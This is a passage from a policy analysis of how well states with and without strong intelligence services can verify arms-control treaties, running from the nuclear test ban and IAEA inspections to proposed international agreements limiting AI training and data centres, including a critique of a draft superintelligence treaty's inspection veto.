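The sensors also limit selective disclosure. A government can keep quiet about an ally's secret reactor, but it cannot stop seismic stations in other countries from recording the ally's nuclear test. Each host country owns its station and could switch it off, but stations elsewhere would still record a large explosion. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) judges that the system can reliably detect all but the smallest test explosions in any environment. A government may need its own satellites and other NTM to detect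 the smallest ones.

### The bargain over NTM

China and Pakistan wanted to keep NTM out of the test-ban treaty altogether, and several non-aligned states shared their concerns. According to the Acronym Institute, they objected mainly because not every party would have access to the information, and because accepting one kind of NTM might legitimise methods of espionage in which Western countries were ahead. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that using NTM to trigger inspections would put most parties in "an extremely unequal position". Pakistan's foreign minister warned that such information could be "subjective, selective and unreliable".

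China and Pakistan wanted the International Monitoring System to include its own satellites and sensors for the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Most delegations were unwilling to pay for the satellites. The United States and Russia opposed including them, though both expected to supplement the system's sensors with satellite data.

Other governments looked for a compromise. Australia, following an earlier French idea, suggested different voting rules for different evidence. An inspection requested on the basis of IMS data would go ahead unless two thirds of the council voted against it, while one requested on the basis of NTM alone would need two thirds in favour. Under Iran's draft, only IMS data could justify an inspection, although a state could submit other information in support. South Africa wanted the test-ban organisation to assess the NTM evidence.

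The United States rejected these compromises and called the issue a "treaty breaker". It wanted strong verification, and it also needed the Senate's approval. If the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could not use their own information, they might refuse to certify that the treaty was verifiable.

The final text largely gave the Americans what they wanted. Paragraph 5 of Article IV lets a party use information from NTM if it was collected in line with international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty. Paragraph 37 lets a party base a request for an inspection on IMS data, on relevant technical information from NTM, or on both. The Russians understood the reference to international law to exclude espionage. On that reading, a stolen document could not justify an inspection, although a government might use it to decide where to point its satellites.

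A request for an inspection must give the estimated location and time of the suspected explosion and include all the data it relies on. The Director-General sends the request to every party within 24 hours. A government that wants an inspection therefore has to reveal some of its evidence, as Rauf and Kelley would like accusers to do at the IAEA.

Once China had accepted NTM, it tried to make inspections harder to approve. The United States wanted them to go ahead unless a majority of the council objected. The chairman proposed requiring a simple majority in favour, or 26 of the 51 votes. China held out for more, and the treaty requires 30, with a decision due within 96 hours. The higher threshold makes it harder to harass a state with unfounded requests, but it also means that a small state with good evidence must persuade more governments.

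No government has requested an inspection under these rules, because the treaty is not in force. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first have not done so. According to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

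### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of having secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) replied the same day that its International Monitoring System (IMS) had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test. The system can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

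On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said the explosion had occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, with a seismic magnitude of about 2.75. The American case relied on PS23, a station in Kazakhstan that belongs to the shared network, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

The CTBTO then confirmed that its system had recorded two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organisation could not confidently determine their cause from these data. The approximate coordinates it gave were about 60 kilometres apart.

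The CTBTO's two statements are compatible. In the first, it meant that its system had identified nothing as a nuclear test, not that it had recorded no tremors. Other governments could therefore confirm that the ground shook at the time the Americans gave, but not that a nuclear explosion caused it. A weak signal does not show that an explosion was small, because a large underground cavity can muffle the shock, as Daley notes. If American agencies had other evidence of the cause, it was not in the shared data.

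China denied the test and accused the United States of "fabricating a pretext for resuming nuclear testing", according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a comment from the Japanese research institute JIIA. Each government had an interest in its own version. President Trump had announced that the United States would resume testing before his government accused China, and China would have been unlikely to admit to a secret explosion.

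Researchers outside government also tried to check the claim. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, examined pictures of the test site. The researchers also searched several geological databases but found no seismic event at the site that day. The United States Geological Survey had recorded an earthquake, but it was about 200 kilometres away and later in the day. These databases apparently lacked the weak signals that the IMS had recorded, so the IMS gave its members evidence that the researchers did not find in public sources.

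Inspectors might have learned more if they had gone soon after the event, when radioactive gas could still have been seeping out. But the accusation came more than five years later, and the treaty that would have allowed an inspection was not in force. The United States and China are among the nine states that have prevented it from taking effect.

### Buying satellite images

Commercial satellites now provide many of the pictures that France wanted from an international agency. They cannot show everything that a leading spy satellite can, but for many kinds of large building they would raise B's chance of detection in the numerical example well above 10 per cent.

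Access to commercial satellite images is less secure than access to data under the test-ban treaty, because the buyer has no right to the images. In March 2025, during a dispute between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to a US government service that supplies commercial satellite images, including those of the American company Maxar. Ukraine could still obtain images from European suppliers, but it had lost an important source during a war. The United States restored access within days, after talks between the two governments.

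Governments can also limit how much detail their companies' satellite images show of particular countries. Since 1997 American law has barred companies from selling images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. In practice, companies could sell nothing sharper than two metres until 2020, when American regulators changed the limit to 40 centimetres. For most of that time, anyone who relied on American companies could examine Iran's nuclear sites in more detail than Israel's. Competition from foreign sellers eventually weakened the restriction, and a state that can buy images from several countries depends less on what any one government allows.

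### The IAEA's laboratories and analysts

The IAEA also buys commercial satellite images and employs analysts to interpret them. At Turquzabad, they established when the ground was cleared. A government on the Board that has no analysts of its own can read their conclusions in the Director General's reports. It need not worry that a foreign intelligence service left out inconvenient images, although the IAEA's analysts may have chosen the site because of a foreign tip.

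The IAEA analyses samples at its own laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and at a network of laboratories in member states. Around 2010, nearly all of the national laboratories were in Western countries, which might worry an accused state elsewhere. The IAEA reduces the risk of bias by sending samples under code numbers, so the laboratory does not know where they came from. It can also send parts of the same sample to different laboratories and compare the results.

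These arrangements spare a developing country the cost of the equipment and experts, but they do not let it redo the analysis as it could with seismic data. Publishing everything the IAEA collects would be difficult because inspectors see industrial secrets and information that could help someone build a weapon, whereas a seismic signal reveals much less.

Some people have suggested that the IAEA collect intelligence itself. In the Washington Institute's *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2009), Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former intelligence chief at the US Department of Energy, proposed a small intelligence office with officers on loan from governments. The officers would infiltrate the black market in nuclear material and perhaps try to obtain enough for a bomb, to demonstrate the danger. Mowatt-Larssen expected intelligence agencies to fear leaks, particularly because nobody could prosecute IAEA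 employees for them, and some people to object to mixing intelligence work with safeguards.

He thought a careful plan could deal with these problems, but borrowing officers is hard to defend after what happened at UNSCOM. Most experienced officers would probably come from the strongest intelligence services, and other member states could not be sure that those services received nothing in return. Such an office would give the IAEA more evidence of its own but do little to reassure states that already suspected it of working for Western intelligence.

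### What remains unequal

An inspectorate gives weaker states access they could not get alone. Few governments could persuade Iran to let their own officials take swabs from the walls of a warehouse, but IAEA inspectors took them on behalf of all member states. Members of the Board then had the same findings when they voted, though they could not repeat the tests.

However, well-informed states can protect their friends by keeping suspicions about them from board members, who cannot vote on what they have never heard about. The CTBT's sensors avoid this problem for explosions above their detection threshold. For smaller explosions, a request for an inspection may have to rely on national technical means, and a government with good satellites can choose whether to make that request.

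Strong states also tend to find out earlier. Germany and Sweden originally wanted the CTBT to ban preparations for a test as well as the explosion. Germany later suggested that the council should at least be able to consider signs of an imminent test, but the negotiators dropped both proposals. The IMS was built to detect explosions, so a government that relied on it would learn of a test only once it had happened, while a government with satellites might have watched workers dig a tunnel and lay cables for months beforehand.

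The gap between the IAEA and a strong intelligence service is greatest when a country shuts inspectors out, as Iran has done at its bombed nuclear sites. The IAEA can still study commercial images, but it can't take samples or check seals, while the intelligence service may still have agents in the country and access to its communications. A host government has less control over evidence that crosses its borders. China could not have stopped the station in Kazakhstan from recording the tremors of June 2020, but an enrichment plant under a mountain produces no comparable signal for other countries to record.

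## Would states with strong intelligence services see more of a hidden AI programme?

An enrichment plant has one purpose, so inspectors who find one know what to ask about. A data centre could be forecasting the weather, running an online shop or training an AI system that a treaty forbids, and it would look much the same from outside. States with strong intelligence services might therefore have an even larger advantage under a treaty limiting AI than they have with nuclear weapons. But the biggest AI sites are enormous, and researchers with no secret sources already track many of them.

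### What there would be to find

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, often for months. Analysts usually measure computing power in multiples of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. An agreement could require states to declare their large data centres, restrict who may buy chips, limit the size of training runs or forbid certain research.

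An undeclared data centre would leave the most physical evidence, because it needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s would need about 120 megawatts.

Diverted chips, meaning chips that go to a buyer the rules exclude, are harder to spot because a crate of them looks like any other crate of electronics. But somebody has to order, ship and pay for them, so there are usually records, even if some are false.

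A prohibited training run in a declared data centre might leave no trace outside the building, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an existing one. The two tasks can use different amounts of power, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power measurements could reliably tell them apart if a government were trying to deceive the observer. Restricted research may leave even less evidence, perhaps only files, messages and a few researchers' memories.

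The sites that monitors need to find are also getting smaller. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. They also expect that developers will be able to spread one training run over many sites, so monitors may have to look for small data centres as well as large ones.

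### What each channel could show

Ordinary satellite photographs can show a new data centre, its cooling equipment and its electrical substation, and repeated pictures show how fast it is growing. They do not show which chips are inside. This is the most widely available source of evidence because such images are sold commercially, though the leading satellite powers have much larger fleets. China has more than 640 remote-sensing satellites, second only to the United States, according to the Hindustan Times' *How Chinese satellites have boosted Iran’s war effort*.

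Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, which infrared images record, so an early survey by Wasil, Reed and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), considered infrared particularly promising. However, factories and power stations are also warm, and thermal images are usually coarser than ordinary photographs. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that heat would probably reveal a working underwater data centre only in very shallow or calm water.

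Electricity use gives a rough measure of how much computing a site can do. At Scher and Thiergart's rate, a data centre drawing 60 megawatts could run about 50,000 H100s. If its owner had declared only 20,000, which need 24 megawatts, the other 36 megawatts would need an explanation. The owner might have a good one, such as less efficient chips or machines not used for AI. Foreign governments also cannot normally find out how much electricity a site uses without help from the electricity company, or from an agent or hacker who can obtain its records.

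Customs records can show an unexpected surge in chip imports, and bank records can show who paid. Both favour the countries that goods and money pass through, which are not necessarily those with the best spies. The main weakness is false paperwork. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the server makers Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. The case appears in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), an argument against any AI treaty from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute. Customs records also don't cover chips that a country makes for itself.

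Digging a large underground hall produces spoil, truck traffic and vibrations. Satellites can photograph the spoil and trucks, and seismic sensors can record the vibrations if they are close enough, but mines and railway tunnels produce the same signs. According to the 2026 study of underwater data centres, an underground data centre might be easier to detect than an underwater one once finished, but the underwater one would be harder to hide during construction.

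Intercepted messages might show, for instance, that a supposed weather centre is training a military model. Encryption hides the content of many messages, but records of who contacts whom may still be informative. Few states can intercept messages worldwide, but a neighbouring state may be able to intercept those sent near the border.

Cyber access could provide the most direct evidence of a prohibited training run, because a developer's computers hold the code, schedules and training logs. But a state can lose that access without warning when the target repairs a flaw or disconnects a network. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider cyber attacks and other intelligence operations unlikely to give a state reliable, continuing access to everything a rival's data centres compute.

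Insiders can explain what the machines are doing and why. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted 287 people publicly credited with working on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. These totals probably leave out builders and suppliers. A secret project could employ fewer people and vet them carefully. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI systems may take over some of the work, which would leave fewer people who could talk.

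| Channel | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment, substations | Cannot show the chips or their use | Satellite powers; anyone able to buy images |
| Infrared images | Heat from a working site | Other industry is warm too | Satellite powers; some commercial buyers |
| Power use | Rough computing capacity | Depends on the type of chip; meter readings are hard to obtain | The host state; others with access to grid records |
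| Customs records | Unusual imports of chips and equipment | False paperwork; domestic chips | Exporting, importing and transit states |
| Financial records | Buyers and payments | Hidden ownership | States whose banks handle the payments |
| Underground-construction sensing | Excavation and traffic | Resembles mining and civil works | Satellite powers; states with sensors nearby |
| Intercepts | Purpose of a site, links between organisations | Encryption | A few large services and their allies; neighbours |
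| Cyber access | Code, logs, purchase orders | Access may be brief or incomplete | States with strong cyber services |
| Insiders | Almost any violation | Small, loyal teams; false reports | Any state with contacts; an inspectorate with a whistleblower programme |

### What experts think is feasible

Wasil and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a state could use its own means to detect large AI sites and unusual patterns in energy, imports and payments. They thought these means would be much weaker against violations in software or a determined effort to hide a programme.

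Scher and Thiergart suggest that searching for data centres may work if a treaty covers only sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips, but that a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000. Only a small share of the world's data centres house AI chips, so a search would also turn up many irrelevant ones. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips from the factory onwards and use intelligence to support the tracking.

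Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about intelligence. They count it as one of six layers of verification, alongside security features in chips, two kinds of monitoring device, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. But they also say it is unclear how effective intelligence would be, and they treat satellite images as only a supplement because a state could find ways around them. Their report, a RAND working paper, had not been formally peer reviewed.

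Harack and colleagues expect states to learn the broad shape of one another's investment in computing and power by unilateral means. They think this would discourage undeclared sites but help little in finding out what the chips compute. For rules about training, their caution seems better founded than the idea that intelligence could be a complete layer of verification. One good agent may be enough to prove a violation, but if all of a country's agents report nothing, a violation may still be happening somewhere they have no access.

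All four reports rely on earlier research and expert judgement, and some also use interviews. None describes a trial in which somebody hid a data centre and an intelligence agency tried to find it. Two studies from 2026 add more detailed estimates, but neither includes a field test.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers how to detect sites with 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Some methods work from a distance, while others need access to a country's airspace or cooperation from its electricity companies. The paper finds that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out with full confidence.

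The same study sets an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. It traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them, and reports that much of the rest is probably traceable too. That leaves roughly a million chips unaccounted for. This limit is not very reassuring, because it is about ten times the size of the largest hidden site the study covers. The study does not estimate how well an agency could detect a hidden cluster by combining all its methods, which it describes as hard to judge from public information. A weaker state would need that estimate more than any other figure to know how far behind it was.

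The study of underwater data centres finds that one could support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Satellite images would probably be a powerful way to track its construction, especially if combined with monitoring of suppliers. A finished site would be much harder to detect, though maintenance might reveal it. A state that photographed the coast regularly from the beginning would therefore have a large advantage over one that started looking after a rumour.

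### Why better spies would help

Suppose a treaty limits training, and a country declares a data centre with 50,000 chips, saying they are used only to answer customers' questions. A small state could buy a satellite image and confirm that the building was about the right size. An intelligence agency that had copied the operators' schedules might learn that half the chips had spent a month training a forbidden model. The small state would learn this only if the agency's government chose to share it.

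A strong service is also better at finding physical sites, because it has a better idea of where to look. An intercepted order for cooling equipment might lead its analysts to one industrial estate, where even a commercial satellite image would show the new building. A state without the intercept could buy the same image, but it would first have to pick that estate out of thousands. Comparing only the two states' satellite images would therefore understate the gap between them.

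Baker and colleagues recognise that intelligence would not be equally useful to every state, and suggest that weaker states could rely on stronger ones. In a treaty that included the United States and China, a third country might trust each to catch the other's violations, since both would want to expose them.

This is reasonable for violations that threaten a rival, but each power could still shield its friends by disclosing selectively. If both powers were breaking the same rule, each might also stay silent to avoid a public argument about its own conduct. An inspectorate would have similar difficulties because, as Baker and colleagues note, it would lack the major states' intelligence capabilities and depend on those states to share intelligence.

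### Sites that outsiders already track

Independent researchers can learn a lot about large data centres without spies. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes a map of them based on satellite and aerial images, land-use maps and permits for gas turbines. One of Epoch's researchers told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that many people outside the industry have no access to its private data. The map is meant to give them a public alternative.

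The method depends mainly on cooling. Analysts count the cooling units on and around a building, measure their fans and work out how much heat they can remove, which gives an estimate of the electricity the computers use. For example, Epoch put the power demand of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at about 691 megawatts, according to Jacobs in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*.

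Epoch has also studied a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch estimated the campus's capacity at 286 megawatts from its cooling equipment. The estimate was plausible, since the substation could supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230. Epoch also estimated from Huawei's chip sales that the campus held about 113,000 of the company's own chips, equivalent to some 81,000 H100s. It used sales data because pictures could not show the number of chips.

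A second site in Inner Mongolia grew almost as publicly. Al Jazeera's open-source unit used satellite images to track a campus at Ulanqab as it replaced farmland and a small village in about 15 months, according to Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*. The first phase opened with a capacity of about 200 megawatts.

These estimates are too rough to enforce a precise limit. Jacobs notes that uncertainty about fan speed alone can change the result by a factor of two. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* reports that Epoch is 80 per cent confident that the true capacity lies between 66 and 150 per cent of its estimate. If a treaty capped sites at 120 megawatts and Epoch estimated one at 100, the site might be well under the cap or well over it.

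The map also left out most of the world's AI computing. PurePC reports that the map's thirteen large American sites held about 15 per cent of the computing power that chip makers had delivered by November 2025, equivalent to some 2.5 million H100s. Jacobs says the sites Epoch missed held 15 per cent, but this looks like a misreading, since thirteen sites could hardly hold the other 85 per cent. Epoch acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses the computers.

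More importantly, most of the owners were not trying to deceive a treaty partner. Huawei itself had announced the Horinger campus. Epoch's success therefore shows that outsiders can check a declared site, and it suggests that keeping a site of several hundred megawatts secret would be very risky. It does not show that they could find a small site whose owner was determined to hide it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements, and as one verification method among several.

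### What suppliers know

Chip makers and their customers hold better records than any satellite could provide. Fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The order books of Dutch and Taiwanese companies could show where new chips are coming from and who can make more, even though neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is a leading intelligence power.

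Such records would also be easier to share with an inspectorate than secret intelligence. Companies would worry about commercial secrets, but a sales ledger does not expose an agent or reveal how much detail a satellite can capture. An inspectorate could compare the seller's records with the buyer's declaration, much as the IAEA compares accounts of nuclear material, and then count a sample of the chips.

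The records are less useful further from the factory, because buyers can resell chips and customers can rent them without owning them. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven organisations seeking to use restricted American chips through cloud services. In such cases, every chip may be in its declared building while the user is in another country.

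Supplier records also favour some states over others. American officials can ask Nvidia about its sales, but they cannot demand sales records from Huawei. The more of its own chips China makes, the less other governments will learn about its programme from foreign suppliers' records, and the more they will have to rely on estimates or espionage.

### When checking looks like theft

An intelligence agency that enters an AI developer's network to read its training logs may also be able to take the model, whereas an agency that photographs a missile by satellite does not obtain the missile. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who copies them can run it on suitable hardware. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that adversaries could easily deploy stolen weights that cost hundreds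 of millions of dollars in computing, data and labour to produce. The files are very large, however, which makes them easier to defend.

A government that discovers an intruder in such a network cannot easily tell whether the purpose was verification or theft, and the same agency might want both. A cyber version of the 1972 promise not to interfere with satellites is therefore hard to imagine. Washington and Moscow could tolerate satellite photography because it did not give either side the other's weapons, whereas a promise not to interfere with foreign hackers would put a country's most valuable models at risk of theft.

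RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes how data centres could protect finished models from the most capable states, using strict partitions and links that let data travel in only one direction. It recommends such sites for national security and emergency work and argues that builders could use proven technology. These defences are meant to prevent theft, but they would probably also keep out an agency that wanted only to check compliance. If they became common, states with strong cyber services would lose part of their advantage, and other states would be no better informed.

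Physical access may partly replace hacking. Shah and Feldman (2026) point out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that American and Chinese companies rent space in the same commercial data centres, so a spy could walk in and plant a device near a rival's machines. A state with modest cyber skills might manage that, but its target would have as much reason to see it as theft as it would with hacking.

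Cooperative checks might avoid the problem. Both sides could inspect monitoring equipment and then use it to show that a computation followed the rules without revealing the model. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations today, but probably could after five years of serious work. Until then, espionage would remain one of the few ways to learn what a declared data centre was doing, and the most likely of them to cause a dispute.

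### Open and closed societies

A foreign government can learn a lot about American data centres from published sources. Companies need permits, announce their investments and often meet local opposition. CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says* cites one research firm's count of more than 1,300 operating centres and 2,231 more in planning or development. Another firm found that opponents had disrupted at least 45 projects in 27 states in the second quarter of 2026.

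China also publicises its flagship projects, such as those at Horinger and Ulanqab, but its press and residents have less freedom to expose a site that the government wants to keep secret. American openness has limits, though. PurePC notes that developers build some projects under the names of front companies, and a classified programme on a military base would not appear in a planning dispute.

A country's openness could cancel out its advantage in espionage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that public sources would expose half of American violations but only a fifth of Chinese ones, and that Chinese spies would catch a fifth of the American violations that public sources missed. China would then detect 60 per cent of American violations. To detect 60 per cent of Chinese violations, American spies would have to catch half of those that public sources missed. The two governments would be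 equally well informed, even though the American services were two and a half times as effective as the Chinese ones.

Dodge and Hochberg take the idea of asymmetry much further, arguing that American courts would enforce an AI treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its members could ignore it. They add that earlier arms control agreements limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, while an adversary willing to cheat could learn more. They consider verification against such an adversary "almost impossible" because the same model can write a legal brief and plan a fraud. They recommend that the United States keep its lead and deny China the chips and tools it needs.

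Dodge and Hochberg's argument is partly persuasive, because a free press and independent courts do make secret violations harder to sustain, and no inspection of a building can reveal everything a general-purpose model does. But the argument is mostly about whether China would comply, not whether others would notice if it didn't. Dodge and Hochberg cite Soviet cheating as a warning, but American satellites found one Soviet violation, the Krasnoyarsk radar, years before the radar could have worked. Dodge and Hochberg also do not estimate how much more outsiders can see of American AI than of Chinese AI, or compare detection methods.

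Their remedy also depends on an ability they say does not exist. They write that computing power, models and talent cannot be inspected or capped, yet they want strict controls on chips, including those already sold. To enforce such controls, officials would have to know where the chips were and who was using them, which is much of what a treaty on data centres would require. The smuggling cases they describe are evidence of weak enforcement today, and smuggling would be a problem for both export controls and a treaty.

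Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of their article that contains the main passage on verification, and that the ideas in that part came from a conversation between one of them and the model. This does not make the passage wrong, but it offers no new test or expert survey, so it carries less weight than the longer studies of verification, whose judgements are at least specific enough to check.

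Other countries may be affected more than either great power. A small state with no spies can read American permits and protest leaflets as easily as Beijing can, so it would probably learn of more American violations than Chinese ones. For much of its other information, it would depend on what Washington chose to share.

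## How do proposed AI agreements divide the evidence between states and an inspectorate?

No AI agreement with international verification is in force. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers work, have so far agreed only to a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, both announced in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The channel gives neither side a new way to check on the other, because each government decides what to report about accidents at home. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

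Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government included this in its written statements, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

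For now, an AI inspectorate exists only in proposals, and these differ widely in how much they would leave to national intelligence.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Of the proposed agreements, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) leaves the most to the two leading powers. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for this, and they offer their numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

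Article I commits each party not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. It also denies states outside the agreement any AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A country that wanted a large modern data centre would therefore have to join, even if it disliked the terms.

Article II of the new draft defines national technical means (NTM) to include cyber and signals capabilities as well as satellites. By contrast, the 1972 agreements left the term undefined, and Russia understood the test-ban treaty to exclude espionage. Under the new definition, a government could argue that copying files from a foreign developer's network was legitimate verification. That argument would mostly help states with strong cyber services. The definition covers only uses "consistent with this Agreement", so the parties could still dispute which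 intrusions qualify. If the agreement also prohibited interference with NTM, as earlier treaties did, a company that fixed a security flaw might be accused of a violation.

Article III creates an inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, and an Executive Council to supervise it. The Council initially has two members, the United States and China. It appoints and can recall the inspectorate's Director-General, and it sets the budget, which Council members pay. The Council's proactive decisions require consensus, and any member can veto the inspectorate's decisions. In an emergency the Director-General can change some limits alone, but the changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. Scher and colleagues modelled the Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that Board decides by majority, so no single government can block a decision.

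The article lists seven divisions of the inspectorate, none of which is assigned to collect intelligence. One, Information Consolidation, would presumably combine what others supply. To find existing chips, the plan relies on member states' intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, as well as supply-chain records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections.

Article IV prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, slightly less than developers used for some leading models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from inspectors representing the United States and China, who must be on site, and either country's inspectors can refuse. The inspectorate must also share information about declared training runs with both governments. If a French company wanted to train a medium-sized model, American and Chinese inspectors would therefore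 review its code and decide whether it could go ahead, while France would have no such right over American or Chinese companies.

Article V requires each party to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. Each party must also give the inspectorate a register of the chips' locations, types and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. It must announce transfers 14 days ahead and wait for approval. The limit is meant to make violations outside these facilities very slow. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

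The registers would give the inspectorate a good deal of evidence that no intelligence agency had selected. But an owner who hides chips will leave them off the register, and the inspectorate may still need a tip to find them.

### A tip from a third state

Suppose an electrician tells Brazil's intelligence service that a warehouse in China holds 5,000 undeclared H100s and that somebody is training a model on them.

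Brazil might have to report a training run it discovered in China. Under Article IV, a party that discovers a run above the thresholds, "whether through the Party's own verification efforts or otherwise", must report it to the inspectorate and halt it. Since Brazil cannot halt a run in China, the drafters may have been thinking only of runs on a party's own territory. If the duty also covers runs abroad, it is much stricter than the IAEA's Statute, which says only that members "should" share useful information. In that case it would also prohibit selective disclosure, though nobody could tell whether a government that reported nothing had discovered anything.

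The inspectorate would compare the tip with China's register and perhaps with satellite images. To pursue the matter through a challenge inspection, it would need the Council's approval. This appears to count as a proactive decision, which requires consensus, so either member of the Council could veto it. China could therefore block an inspection of its own warehouse, the United States could block one of a warehouse in Texas, and each could protect an ally in the same way.

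Existing inspection systems make it harder for one government to do this.

| System | Who can ask to inspect a suspected site | What can stop the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | The Secretariat | The suspected state's refusal, though the Board can demand access |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any party | Three quarters of the executive council voting against |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty (not in force) | Any party | Fewer than 30 of 51 council members voting in favour |
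| Draft superintelligence agreement | A party | An objection from the United States or China |

Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, but the voting rule is almost the reverse.

Even if the Council approved the inspection, Brazil might not learn what happened inside the Council. The Council can invite other parties to its discussions and give them sensitive information, but it chooses which ones.

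Delay could also make the tip useless. At half their rated speed, 5,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in less than five days. That limit is deliberately cautious, and a run a hundred times larger would take the same chips more than a year, so an inspection after a month might still prevent the most dangerous outcome. But by then, a smaller model that exceeded the limit might already be finished and copied elsewhere.

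Brazil could avoid the Council by giving the tip to Washington, which has its own satellites and more ways to put pressure on China. That would probably be most effective, but Washington would then decide what to do with the information. If the warehouse were in Texas, Brazil could turn to Beijing instead. If it were in a country that both powers wanted to protect, Brazil could do little except publish the tip, which might expose the electrician.

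### Why the draft favours two powers

Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement mainly by arguing that no agreement could work without the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Each government would also suspect the other of hiding chips, so each must be able to check for itself. The draft is meant to provide this assurance without interfering with existing intelligence work. It is also meant to let the parties change the rules quickly, since few governments have to agree.

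There is also little precedent for an inspectorate that could replace national intelligence. The IAEA depends on its members for intelligence, and states never set up the international satellite monitoring agency that France proposed. An AI treaty that depended on an international intelligence service would probably have to wait a very long time.

These are good reasons for letting the two powers run their own checks, but weaker reasons for letting either power stop everyone else's. The United States could remain confident about China through its own intelligence even if it had no veto over inspections in Texas. The veto protects secrets, and the United States and China may not join without it, but it doesn't help anyone detect violations.

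The veto might do little harm between the United States and China. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would treat the refusal as evidence and could watch the site more closely, impose sanctions or leave the agreement. Brazil would have the same reason for suspicion but fewer ways to follow it up.

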